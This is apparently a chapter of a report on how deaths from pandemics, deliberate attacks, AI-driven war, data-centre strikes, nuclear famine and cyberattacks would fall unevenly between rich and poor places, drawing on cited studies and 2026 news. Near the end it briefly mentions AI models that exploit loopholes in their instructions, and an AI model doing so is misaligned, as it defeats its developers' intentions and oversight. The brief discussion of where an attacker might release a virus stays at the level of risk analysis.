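COVID-19 at first seemed to reverse the pattern of 1918. By the end of September 2021, high-income and upper-middle-income countries had 48% of the world's people but 53% of the estimated deaths (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*). They had about 22% more deaths per head than poorer countries, even though they had vaccinated many more people. The richer group includes Brazil and China as well as Switzerland.

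Age explains much of the difference between countries in the share of infected people who die. Bollyky and colleagues estimated this share for 177 countries. It ranged from about 0.5 in 1,000 in Singapore to 16.6 in 1,000 in Portugal, which has an unusually old population. Age explained about 47% of the variation between countries (plausible range 18% to 68%), while income per head explained only 3%.

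Poorer countries again fare worse when researchers compare people of the same age. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* (Schumacher, Kyu and colleagues, 2024) estimated excess mortality for 2020 and 2021. Before adjustment for age, Bulgaria had the highest rate, at 521 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year. After adjustment, the highest rates were in Eswatini (993), Lesotho (874) and Somalia (716). Eswatini's unadjusted rate was only 391, because the country has few old people.

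These figures are uncertain for the poorest countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has never registered more than 8.7% of its deaths, so Schumacher and colleagues had to estimate many countries' losses with statistical models. Their figures come from the same research programme as those of Bollyky and colleagues. Other scientists have criticised the programme's estimates as too high, and those for Denmark were up to ten times higher than rival estimates.

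Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, avoided some of these problems by using about 30 countries that publish weekly death counts. After adjusting for age, he found a rank correlation of −0.69 between excess mortality and income per head. A correlation of −1 would mean that a richer country always had lower excess mortality than a poorer one, and 0 would mean no relationship. But the advantage levelled off among the richest countries. The United States, for example, was much richer than New Zealand and had far more excess deaths. Income inequality within countries had no significant link with mortality. Most countries in the sample were rich, so these results provide little evidence about poor countries such as Somalia.

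*Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development* (Nenoff, Habershon and colleagues, 2026) found that upper-middle-income countries had more excess deaths, as a percentage of the deaths expected in a normal year, than either richer or poorer countries. Its main analysis excluded Peru, where deaths roughly doubled, as an outlier. Upper-middle-income countries probably fared badly because many have fairly old populations but weaker health care than rich countries.

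*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries and found that emerging economies had higher excess mortality than advanced economies in 2020 and 2021, but that the two groups hardly differed from 2022. Part of the gap was in deaths that officials had not attributed to COVID-19. These deaths raised total mortality by about 10% in both 2020 and 2021 in the typical emerging economy, but stayed near zero in advanced economies.

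Jang and colleagues took this as a sign that health care and other systems broke down more often in emerging economies. If they are right, this counts against Osterholm's view that rich countries would be the fragile ones. However, untested COVID-19 cases may account for some of the extra deaths. COVID-19 was also much less dangerous to working-age people than the 1918 influenza, so it put less strain on farms, ports and power stations than Osterholm had in mind.

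For a scheme that pays people in proportion to risk, the age-adjusted rate helps compare people of the same age in different countries, such as a 70-year-old in Lesotho and one in Portugal. The unadjusted rate is closer to the average resident's actual chance of dying, and an old person's extra risk is still real even though it is due to age. Paying by the chance of death alone would have sent the largest COVID-19 payments to the oldest people, while paying by years of life lost would have shifted money towards the young. Madden puts the loss at about 69 years for a death at 20 and 13 for a death at 80.

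The national average would have greatly exaggerated the risk to the girl in Azerbaijan. Schumacher and colleagues estimated that her country's excess mortality was more than twice the world average, but death rates among children under 15 around the world generally held steady or kept falling during the pandemic.

### Prepared countries and trusting ones

Before COVID-19, experts had scored countries on their readiness for a pandemic. Bollyky and colleagues compared 12 measures of preparedness and 7 of health-care capacity with COVID-19 infection and fatality rates, adjusting for factors such as age, income and population density. Countries with better scores did not have meaningfully lower infection or fatality rates, so a compensation fund could not have relied on the scores to estimate exposure.

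Jang and colleagues found lower excess mortality in better-prepared countries in 2020 and 2021 when they analyzed all 59 countries together. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies had higher preparedness scores and fewer excess deaths, so the scores were probably measuring general wealth and stability more than readiness for disease. Scores for early detection and for a country's wider social and political risks predicted excess mortality better than the other scores.

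Trust predicted infections better. Countries where more people said that most others could be trusted had fewer infections, as did countries where people had more confidence in the government. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that there might have been 40% fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, and 13% fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government. Both figures assume that trust itself prevented the infections. Countries with little trust also tended to have more corruption and more unequal incomes, which may explain some of the difference.

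These results fit a broader idea of state capacity, because a government can own plenty of ventilators and still fail to persuade people to stay at home. Among middle-income and high-income countries, those with more trust and less corruption also vaccinated more of their people. But the background conditions Bollyky and colleagues examined, such as climate, altitude, income and population density, left about 61% of the variation in infection rates unexplained, so predictions of who would catch the next virus based on national characteristics would often be wrong.

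### Why islands did well

In seven places, fewer people died in 2020 and 2021 combined than Schumacher and colleagues would have expected without a pandemic. They were Taiwan, Japan, New Zealand, Iceland, Barbados, Antigua and Barbuda, and Mongolia. All except Mongolia are islands or island groups. Deaths can fall below the expected number because measures against a pandemic virus also stop other viruses, such as seasonal influenza.

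An island government can control arrivals at a few ports and airports. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, before the virus had spread widely there. But being an island gives little protection if the government acts late, as Britain's did. Britain had one of the largest numbers of excess deaths in Madden's sample. Mongolia kept excess deaths low despite being landlocked, though its population is small and thinly spread.

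Four of the six successful islands are also among the world's richer economies, so their success could be due to geography, wealth or both. Some of the estimates are also uncertain. Mongolia's, for example, is compatible with a moderate rise in deaths.

The advantage also faded with time. Twenty places had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, but only New Zealand and Barbados did in 2021. Keeping the virus out for a year was still very valuable, because vaccines arrived in the meantime. It would have helped less if vaccines had taken five years, unless an island could have stayed closed that long.

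### What a deliberate attack could change

A pandemic would have to be roughly two to four times as deadly as the 1918 influenza to reach LEAP's threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. COVID-19 killed about 0.2% of the world's population in its first two years.

The next table shows what would happen to the two extremes of 1918 if the death rate rose by the same proportion everywhere until it reached 100%.

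| Deadliness compared with 1918 | Deaths in Wisconsin | Deaths in the Central Provinces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.25% | 7.8% | 31 |
| 4 times | 1% | 31% | 31 |
| 12 times | 3% | 94% | 31 |
| 40 times | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| 100 times | 25% | 100% | 4 |

If the pandemic were four times as deadly as the 1918 flu, the figures would be close to the 2% and 30% in the invented example used earlier to calculate exposure. So a gap that large is possible, at least between the best and worst places, in a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The gap must shrink if the pathogen is so deadly that nearly everyone in the worst places dies.

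In practice, the gap would probably begin to shrink sooner, because good care prevents a smaller share of deaths when a disease is extremely lethal. If a virus kills 2% of infected people without care and 0.5% with it, patients without care are four times as likely to die. With one that kills 80% without care and 60% with it, they are only a third more likely to die. Age and earlier illness could matter less for the same reason.

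If the pathogen were very lethal, avoiding infection would matter more than anything else, and wealth would help mainly by paying for isolation. People with remote homes and stored food could stay away from others, while nurses, food workers and power-station operators would have to keep working or let more people die. Death rates could therefore differ less between good and bad hospitals but more between occupations.

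An attacker could also choose where to begin. Someone who released a virus in a major airport would first infect people in rich, well-connected cities, before anyone had a test or a vaccine. A remote village might have several weeks' warning. If the outbreak lasted for years, people in those cities might be among the safest by the second year, as rich countries developed vaccines and bought most of the early supply.

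Releasing a virus in many countries at once would remove much of the islands' advantage. New Zealand had time to watch COVID-19 spread elsewhere and then close its border, but closing a border doesn't stop a virus that is already inside the country. Countries would also be less able to help one another, since all of them would need masks, drugs and doctors at the same time. Places that made their own medicines would do better than places that imported them, and as Osterholm pointed out, some very rich countries are importers.

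Who died would also depend on whether the pathogen was new. Governments might already have vaccines or drugs for a known pathogen, and the richest would probably have the most. Rich countries would start with less of an advantage against a new one, because nobody would have a vaccine at first. If Anthropic is right that its models help more with known weapons than with new ones, the AI-assisted attacks that are easiest now are also those in which existing stockpiles would protect some countries better than others.

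AI may also help stop a pandemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists better detection of pathogens and faster development of vaccines and drugs among the important defences. These could save lives everywhere, but countries with good laboratories and factories would probably benefit first. Even a vaccine designed in a week would not protect people until somebody made and delivered it.

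There is more reason to base payments set in advance on poverty than on age. Poorer places did worse in 1918, and in COVID-19 they generally did worse among people of the same age, although the gap was smaller and less regular. The 1918 influenza was unusually dangerous to young adults, while COVID-19 was unusually dangerous to the old, and nobody can know which age group an engineered pathogen would endanger most until somebody has made it.

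## War, nuclear famine and living near data centres

In a war, a person's exposure depends partly on whether they live near something an enemy wants to destroy, and data centres have recently become targets. But in a large nuclear war, most of the dead would probably be people far from any target, who would starve when harvests failed.

### How AI could lead to a large war

Countries could drift into war through rivalry over AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes this as a second-order risk because the harm comes from the race to develop AI rather than from an AI system's actions. The race raises tension between countries until almost any incident could start a war. The probability of such a chain of events is hard to estimate, and the paper gives no figure.

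During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but their rivalry made wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense. If a contest over AI went the same way, most of the dead would be in poorer countries with no leading AI firms. A direct war between the United States and China would endanger much richer people. It could begin over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

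AI could also make a war more likely by changing how armed forces judge threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI might find the hidden submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on to strike back, or create elaborate deceptions to hide an army's intentions. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to launch them at the first warning.

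In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to assess a computer's report that American missiles were on their way, and he correctly judged it a false alarm. Faster, more automated forces might leave someone in his position with less time or no role. But a good AI system might recognise a false alarm more reliably than the Soviet computer did, so the overall effect of automation is uncertain.

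According to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), several news organisations reported that US forces used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

A country might also start a war to stop somebody else from building superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government will fear for its survival whether or not a rival can control its AI. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it might be able to dominate every other state. The government will therefore threaten to disable the rival's project before it succeeds.

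They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this standoff, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to sabotage. In the early 1960s the US government considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme, but never carried it out.

The sabotage could start with spying and then escalate. Insiders might tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. Missile or bomb strikes on the buildings would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder and adds the AI chip supply chain to the possible targets.

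Hendrycks and colleagues call physical strikes "likely unnecessary" and want states to develop better cyberattacks to avoid the need for them. In case strikes do happen, they recommend building large data centres in remote places, just as the superpowers put missile silos far from major cities. They advise against burying the data centres, because construction would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They also propose inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

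Arnold (2025) raises the main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. The threat works only if each state can tell how close its rivals are to superintelligence, which Arnold argues is much harder than the proposal assumes. A state could miss the signs and fail to act in time, or see signs where there were none, bomb a harmless project and start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means, which would reduce misunderstandings about an attack but not about the progress that provoked it.

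If this kind of deterrence worked, it would delay superintelligence and so lower the risk of extinction, which everyone shares. But it would also add some chance of a war that kills some people and spares others. Total risk could therefore fall while the remaining risk became more unequal.

### What Iran hit in the Gulf

The strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 were probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in any war. On 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, objects struck an Amazon site in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Amazon soon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its data centres there and that another drone had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran’s revenge* that the attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from the firefighting caused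 further damage.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was attacked for its possible support of enemy military and intelligence work. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Amazon declined to comment, and Kahn reports that it was not publicly known whether the strikes had affected any US military computing. The US military and ordinary businesses use much of the same commercial infrastructure, which makes it harder for states to spare consumer data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope they will.

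The failures reached many people who had nothing to do with the war. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists the ride-hailing service Careem and the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay among those reporting outages. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and the investment platform Sarwa also had trouble, including at their contact centres. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that millions of people could not pay for a taxi, order food or check a bank balance. Foreigners make up nearly 89% of the UAE's population, and many of them manage their money mainly through such apps.

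*Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that another strike damaged Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain at the start of April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened US companies. The Guards also said they had targeted an Oracle data centre in Dubai. In July Iran announced a further attack on Amazon in Bahrain, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found no confirmation on Amazon's status page.

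By September, Amazon had given up on recovering customer data held only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

There are no known deaths at the data centres, but this does not establish that nobody died. Amazon did not say in its first updates whether any employees were injured, according to The Sun Daily's *Amazon data centres hit by drones in Gulf conflict* (2026), and Bahrain's interior ministry gave no casualty figures for the April fire.

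Other parts of the Gulf were more dangerous. By 10 May the UAE had counted 15 deaths and 245 injuries from the Iranian attacks, or between one and two deaths per million residents. Its air defences had destroyed more than 2,800 missiles and drones by then, and falling interception debris caused several of the deaths. One piece struck a vehicle in Dubai, and others killed people in residential areas and on a farm. The civilian victims included Pakistani, Indian, Bangladeshi and Egyptian nationals. Most of the people who died were citizens of countries poorer than the UAE, but this does not show that foreigners were at greater risk than citizens, because nine in ten residents are foreign.

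### Neighbours and distant users

The Gulf attacks suggest that someone who lives beside a data centre faces a small extra danger from conventional weapons. Cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines often stand in the open, and an attacker can shut down the whole site by destroying enough of the cooling equipment, without hitting the main building. The people most at risk are staff, firefighters and anyone living close enough for a missed shot, a fuel fire or debris to reach them. Some experts have suggested putting missile defences around data centres in the Middle East. These would protect the computers, but the UAE's experience with debris suggests they could put the neighbours in more danger.

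By a rough calculation, strikes on data centres would add little to the risk of a global catastrophe, but they could greatly increase the danger to people nearby. Suppose a war destroyed 1,000 data centres and each strike killed 100 people, which is far worse than anything in the Gulf. The 100,000 deaths would be about one person in 83,000 worldwide, less than an eight-thousandth of LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity. But if 5,000 people lived or worked close to each site, each of them would have had a 2% chance of dying, more than 1,600 times the world average.

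The few people who live near AI data centres are mostly in rich or powerful countries. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their data on AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. Together, the two countries have about a fifth of the world's people. The data covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, and national shares don't show how many people live near each site, which varies widely. xAI's Colossus supercomputer is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000, while Meta chose a rural Louisiana parish of about 20,000 for its Hyperion data centre.

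Moving data centres to places like rural Louisiana would reduce the expected number of deaths but concentrate the danger on the people who live there. They would bear this risk partly to spare city residents, as people near missile silos already do. Under the Risk Compensation Principle, they would have a stronger claim to compensation than the city residents, though fewer people would have such a claim.

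Distance gives less protection against losing a service, because a bank or other firm may keep its records in a data centre on the other side of the world. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. This works well for a fire or a flood, but in Bahrain the war disrupted more than one zone and the region went offline.

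Amazon told customers in the Gulf to move their computing to other parts of the world, which a large bank with its own engineers could do more easily than a small shop. The outages in March were mainly an inconvenience, and Chan described the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier software failures that affected Amazon's customers worldwide. Distant users would be in physical danger only if the outages also disabled something they needed to stay alive, such as a hospital or a water supply. A digital attack could do the same without any drones.

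### Where the bombs would fall

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In a nuclear war, the blast, heat and early fallout would kill people mainly in the warring countries and in allied countries that host bases or other targets. Many of the victims would be rich by world standards if the United States fought Russia or China, while most would be poor if India fought Pakistan.

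Within a country, the danger depends on what the attacker targets. An attack on cities would kill office workers and people who could not afford to leave. An attack on American missile silos would hit the thinly populated Great Plains, and the wind would then spread the fallout. People with a basement and two weeks of supplies could avoid much of the radiation, but money would not help anyone close to an explosion.

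Data centres probably have only a limited effect on which places are likely to be attacked in a war. The world's largest cluster is in northern Virginia, next to Washington, which an enemy would have reason to attack even without the data centres. But a new AI campus far from any city or military base could make a target of a place that otherwise wouldn't be one. This would matter most if the campus were struck with a nuclear weapon, or if a conventional strike led to nuclear war.

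### The famine that could follow

A nuclear war could also kill people on continents where no bomb fell. Burning cities produce soot, and if the fires are intense enough, the soot rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. It would block some sunlight for years, making growing seasons colder, drier and shorter.

The best-known estimates of the resulting famine come from *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), by Xia, Robock and colleagues. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the results to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, as well as fish catches. They then calculated how much food each country would have once its stores ran out, assuming international food trade had stopped.

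The death estimates assume that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive, 1,911 kilocalories a day, and that everyone else starves by the end of the second year. The first five scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the United States and Russia. The final column gives the upper limit on unequal risk, calculated as before. It uses both kinds of death and the world's population in 2010, the year of the study's food data.

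| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths (millions) | Famine deaths (millions) | Highest possible chance of death, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 | 25 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 | 7.1 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 | 4.6 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 | 3.2 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 | 2.6 |
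| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 | 1.2 |

In every scenario, famine kills at least nine times as many people as the weapons do. All but the smallest war would meet LEAP's threshold. In the largest, more than three-quarters of humanity starves, so even the worst-placed person is only slightly worse off than the average. A few places would still do much better than the rest.

Latitude explains many of the differences between countries. In the scenario with 27 million tonnes of soot, crop calories fall by 30% to 86% in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and North Korea, but by less than 10% in India, Pakistan and Israel. A few degrees of cooling can ruin a harvest in Canada or Russia, where summers are already short, but does less harm in warmer countries. So India and Pakistan, which fight the war in this scenario, could lose less of their harvest to the cold than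 rich countries that stay out of it. However, the model leaves out the damage that bombs and radiation would do to farms, roads and ports.

Smaller harvests in the north would also hurt countries further south. The United States and Russia are among the largest exporters of grain, and they would probably stop exporting it if their own people were short of food. People in African and Middle Eastern countries that rely on imports could then go hungry even if local crops survived.

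Australia does best in the model. It grows far more wheat than it eats, and cooler weather does its wheat little harm or even helps it. New Zealand is also less affected than most countries. In the largest war, most other countries would have fewer calories per person than a body uses at rest. Xia and colleagues warn that Australia and New Zealand would probably receive many refugees. Whether such islands could keep a community going for years is a separate question.

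### How far to trust the famine estimates

The estimates depend mainly on how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues simulated in detail the fires from a war with 100 small weapons. They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, and thought significant global cooling highly unlikely. Robock, Toon and Bardeen (2019) replied that the simulation used a suburban area with much less to burn than the crowded cities of India and Pakistan. If Reisner and colleagues are right, the smaller wars would kill people mostly where the bombs fell, and the risk would be much more unequal. Their simulation is weaker evidence about a war with thousands of larger weapons.

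Newer crop modelling results are broadly consistent with those of Xia and colleagues for a given amount of soot. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, estimated that the world's maize harvest would fall by about 7% after a small regional war and about 80% after the largest war they considered. Farmers could recover some of the loss by switching to varieties that ripen faster, if they could get the seed. But this modelling also assumes an amount of soot, so it can't settle the argument about the fires.

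The death tolls also depend on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assumed that trade would stop completely and that countries would make only limited changes to how they produced and used food. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine in abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) argues that people could avoid much of the famine by eating grain that now goes to animals, planting hardier crops and continuing to ship food to the places that need it. These measures would require working governments and ports, which some of the countries with the most grain might no longer have.

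### When wealth and geography pull in opposite directions

Being rich can put someone in more danger in the first hour of a war and less danger in the second year. Here is an example with invented numbers for four countries in the same nuclear war:

| Country | Killed by the bombs | Survivors who starve | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, attacked, usually exports grain | 20% | 20% | 36% |
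| Poor, not attacked, imports grain | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Rich, not attacked, exports grain | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Poor, not attacked, feeds itself | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The attacked rich country and the poor importer have almost the same death rate, though people die for different reasons. The death rates in the two rich countries differ by a factor of seven. An estimate of exposure based only on national income would be badly wrong for the attacked country, and one based only on a map of likely targets would miss most of the deaths in the poor importer.

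How much wealth helps in the second stage depends on whether countries keep trading. If food is scarce but still on sale, rich importers can outbid poor ones, much as the richest families in Curran's argument take the safest houses. If exporters refuse to sell at any price, a rich city without farmland may be worse off than a poor district that grows its own food. Rich countries that grow grain for livestock have another advantage, because their people can eat the grain instead.

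The UAE is rich enough to have shot down thousands of missiles and drones, and in an ordinary food shortage it could pay almost any price for wheat. But it is close to Iran, grows little of its own food, and got much of what it imports through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran closed during the war.

The girl in Azerbaijan lives in a village that is an unlikely target, but her country buys much of its wheat from Russia and Kazakhstan, where a nuclear winter would severely reduce harvests. Her survival would depend less on her family's savings than on what the village could grow in a colder summer.

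## Cyberattacks, failing infrastructure and the capacity of states

An attacker can cut off a city's electricity or water by hacking the computers that control the equipment. LEAP's forecasters thought AI was most likely to kill 50 people through cyberattacks or through errors it introduces into critical infrastructure. Rich countries depend more on computer-controlled infrastructure than poor countries do, but they also have more spare equipment and more people who can make repairs.

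### From a software flaw to a death

An attack on a power grid has to succeed at several stages before anybody dies. The attacker has to find a flaw in software, write code that exploits it, get into the operator's network and reach the machines that control the power supply. The power then has to stay off longer than people can manage without it.

AI is already very good at the first two stages. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, announced in April, found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security and used in many firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to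 turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Developers have since fixed these flaws.

The later stages depend more on the victim. An intruder who gets into a water company's email may be able to reach its pumps, depending on how the company built its network. If the pumps stop, staff may be able to run them by hand. The table shows what protects people at first and who is in danger once that protection runs out.

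| Service | What helps at first | Who is in danger later |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries and generators | People on ventilators or dialysis, and anyone in extreme heat or cold |
| Water | Storage tanks, wells, bottled water | Infants, the sick, and anyone who drinks untreated water |
| Payments | Cash, or credit from a shopkeeper | Families who can't buy food or medicine |
| Hospital computers | Paper records, other hospitals | Patients who need urgent tests or surgery |

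A failure in one of these services can also cause others to fail. Water pumps need electricity, hospital generators need diesel, and a filling station can't sell diesel if its pumps have no power. A hospital with fuel for three days might get through a two-day power cut without losing a patient, but lose many in a two-week one. Repair time can therefore matter more than the number of people cut off at the start.

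Even a very bad outage would probably fall short of the largest catastrophes. If a long power failure affected everyone in the world and killed 1% of them, about 83 million people would die, a tenth of LEAP's threshold. To reach the threshold, an attack would probably have to stop farms and food deliveries in many countries for months, or help to start a war. But state capacity, including a government's ability to restore power and distribute food, would also affect who survived a war or a pandemic.

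### The case that weak states are more exposed

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for one region. Several of them work at the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group. They argue that developers design most safety tests for conditions in rich countries, and that these tests could miss ways for AI to cause severe harm in Africa.

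They define a severe AI risk as a material risk that a highly capable AI model will kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause losses equal to 5% of a country's annual GDP. Hundreds of deaths within a few weeks would also count. The harm must be sudden and must be something that would not have happened without the AI. By this definition, a loss of about $41 million would be severe in São Tomé and Príncipe, which has the smallest economy in Africa. Under a threshold of $100 billion, like the one Saeri and colleagues used, no loss there could count.

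Ireri and colleagues explain why they measure losses against GDP by comparing a $200 billion disaster in Kenya with one in Britain. Kenya would lose about 150% of its GDP, use up its $10 billion of foreign reserves and probably need an international bailout lasting decades. Britain would lose about 6% of its GDP and could cover most of that with its $175 billion of reserves, then borrow the rest.

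The comparison exaggerates the gap, because an attack could hardly do as much damage in dollars to Kenya as to Britain. If each country instead lost 5% of its GDP, Kenya would lose $6.5 billion, less than its reserves, and Britain would lose $180 billion, slightly more than its own. Britain would still recover more easily, mainly because it has more insurance and can borrow more cheaply.

Like disaster researchers, Ireri and colleagues analyze each route to severe harm in terms of the hazard, the vulnerability of the place, and its exposure. To show that the same hazard can have different outcomes in different places, they cite the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money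 went to eradication.

African infrastructure has little spare capacity. Fewer than half of Africans get electricity that works all or most of the time, and only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal care.

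AI could add to the strain as these systems come to rely on it. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Such tools could save many lives where doctors are scarce. But if a clinic's internet connection failed, a remote human supervisor might be unable to stop an AI system from making a mistake, and a power cut could disable a system that warns of outbreaks. Ireri and colleagues therefore want designs that stay safe without human supervision.

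AI could also harm people who are offline. Somebody abroad might use an AI system to make decisions about them, or an armed group might use AI to write messages inciting violence and spread them by radio, text message and word of mouth. Ireri and colleagues think the danger is greatest in countries already in conflict, which have more people willing to attack others and fewer institutions to stop them.

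Weak state capacity makes a cyberattack more likely to succeed, because nobody enforces security rules. It also slows the response. A country with few electrical engineers, for example, would take longer to restart its grid.

This matters for fairness because the same AI model can reach every country. Some people who work on AI policy accept that dangerous models will spread, and want societies to prepare by strengthening their hospitals, utilities and emergency services. But better security at a hospital in California does not protect one in Malawi, and an attacker could use the same model against both. A firm that released a model because its own country could cope with the misuse would impose a risk on countries that could not. The Risk Compensation Principle was meant for this kind of situation.

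Poorer countries could copy some defences, much as most airports adopted similar security checks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and buy others, such as security software and spare generators. But experienced engineers, public trust in officials and personal contacts at AI firms take much longer to acquire.

Ireri and colleagues think that misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, takes the same forms in Africa as elsewhere. Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and basic designs. A model that learns to exploit a loophole in its instructions will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". African languages and conditions might reveal failures that tests elsewhere had missed, but those failures would already be in the model. If they are right, everyone faces largely the same chance that an AI system goes wrong, and people's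 exposure differs mainly because of what happens after it does.

Their evidence does not show how large that difference is. Figures on clinics and power supplies show that services are fragile, but not how many people would die if an attack interrupted them. The figures can also support the opposite conclusion, because the 60% of health facilities without reliable electricity must already have some way to treat patients when the power fails.

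### The case that less digitised places have less to lose

A hacker can't erase paper records or disable a hand pump. If the national grid failed, an office worker on the thirtieth floor would lose the lift, the lights and probably the water on the first day, while a farming family that eats what it grows, draws water from a well and pays in cash might not notice for some time.

Rich countries also consider themselves at risk. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blames "tech on the cheap", which has left old weaknesses for AI to find. So even in a rich country, many organisations have put off spending that would protect them.

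The most exposed countries may be those that have connected their services to the internet but can't yet defend or repair them well. The Atlantic Council's *The impact of corruption on cybersecurity* points out that developing countries have the fastest-growing number of new internet users, and that attackers have noticed this. Latin America and the Caribbean had the world's highest rate of cyberattacks per internet user. That rate includes attacks of every kind, though, most of which don't endanger lives.

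In an example with invented numbers, an attack cuts off power in three countries, and each day without power kills 10 of every million people who lose it.

| Country | People cut off | Days until repair | Deaths per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, heavily digitised | 95% | 3 | 29 |
| Newly digitised, few engineers | 70% | 30 | 210 |
| Little digitised, few engineers | 15% | 60 | 90 |

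The newly digitised country has about seven times the death rate of the rich one, although fewer of its people lose power. The least digitised country takes longest to recover but has only the second-highest death rate, because most of its people never depended on the grid. The rich country would have a higher death rate than the newly digitised one if a day without power were more than seven times as deadly there. That could happen on the first day, when people who rely on medical equipment at home are in danger, but it is harder to imagine over a month.

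Having few computers protects a community less the longer a cyberattack's disruption lasts. A village with no computers may still need diesel, fertiliser and medicines that arrive through a port, and the port needs computers to track its cargo. If an attack kept ports shut for months, people in the village could die from the shortages.

### Two attacks in 2017

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 gives some support to both sides of the question. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it hit more than 200,000 computers around the world. It disrupted hospitals across England until a young researcher found a way to switch it off, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). England's health service is rich and well organised, but that did not keep the worm out. However, the hospitals it struck could divert ambulances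 to others nearby, which a district with only one hospital could not have done.

A few weeks later, a second piece of malicious code, NotPetya, caused even more damage to companies and governments. It started in an update to accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes, then spread to multinational companies. The shipping firm Maersk lost almost every copy of the data it needed to run its network. It recovered the data from an office in Ghana, where a power cut happened to have taken one machine offline before the attack.

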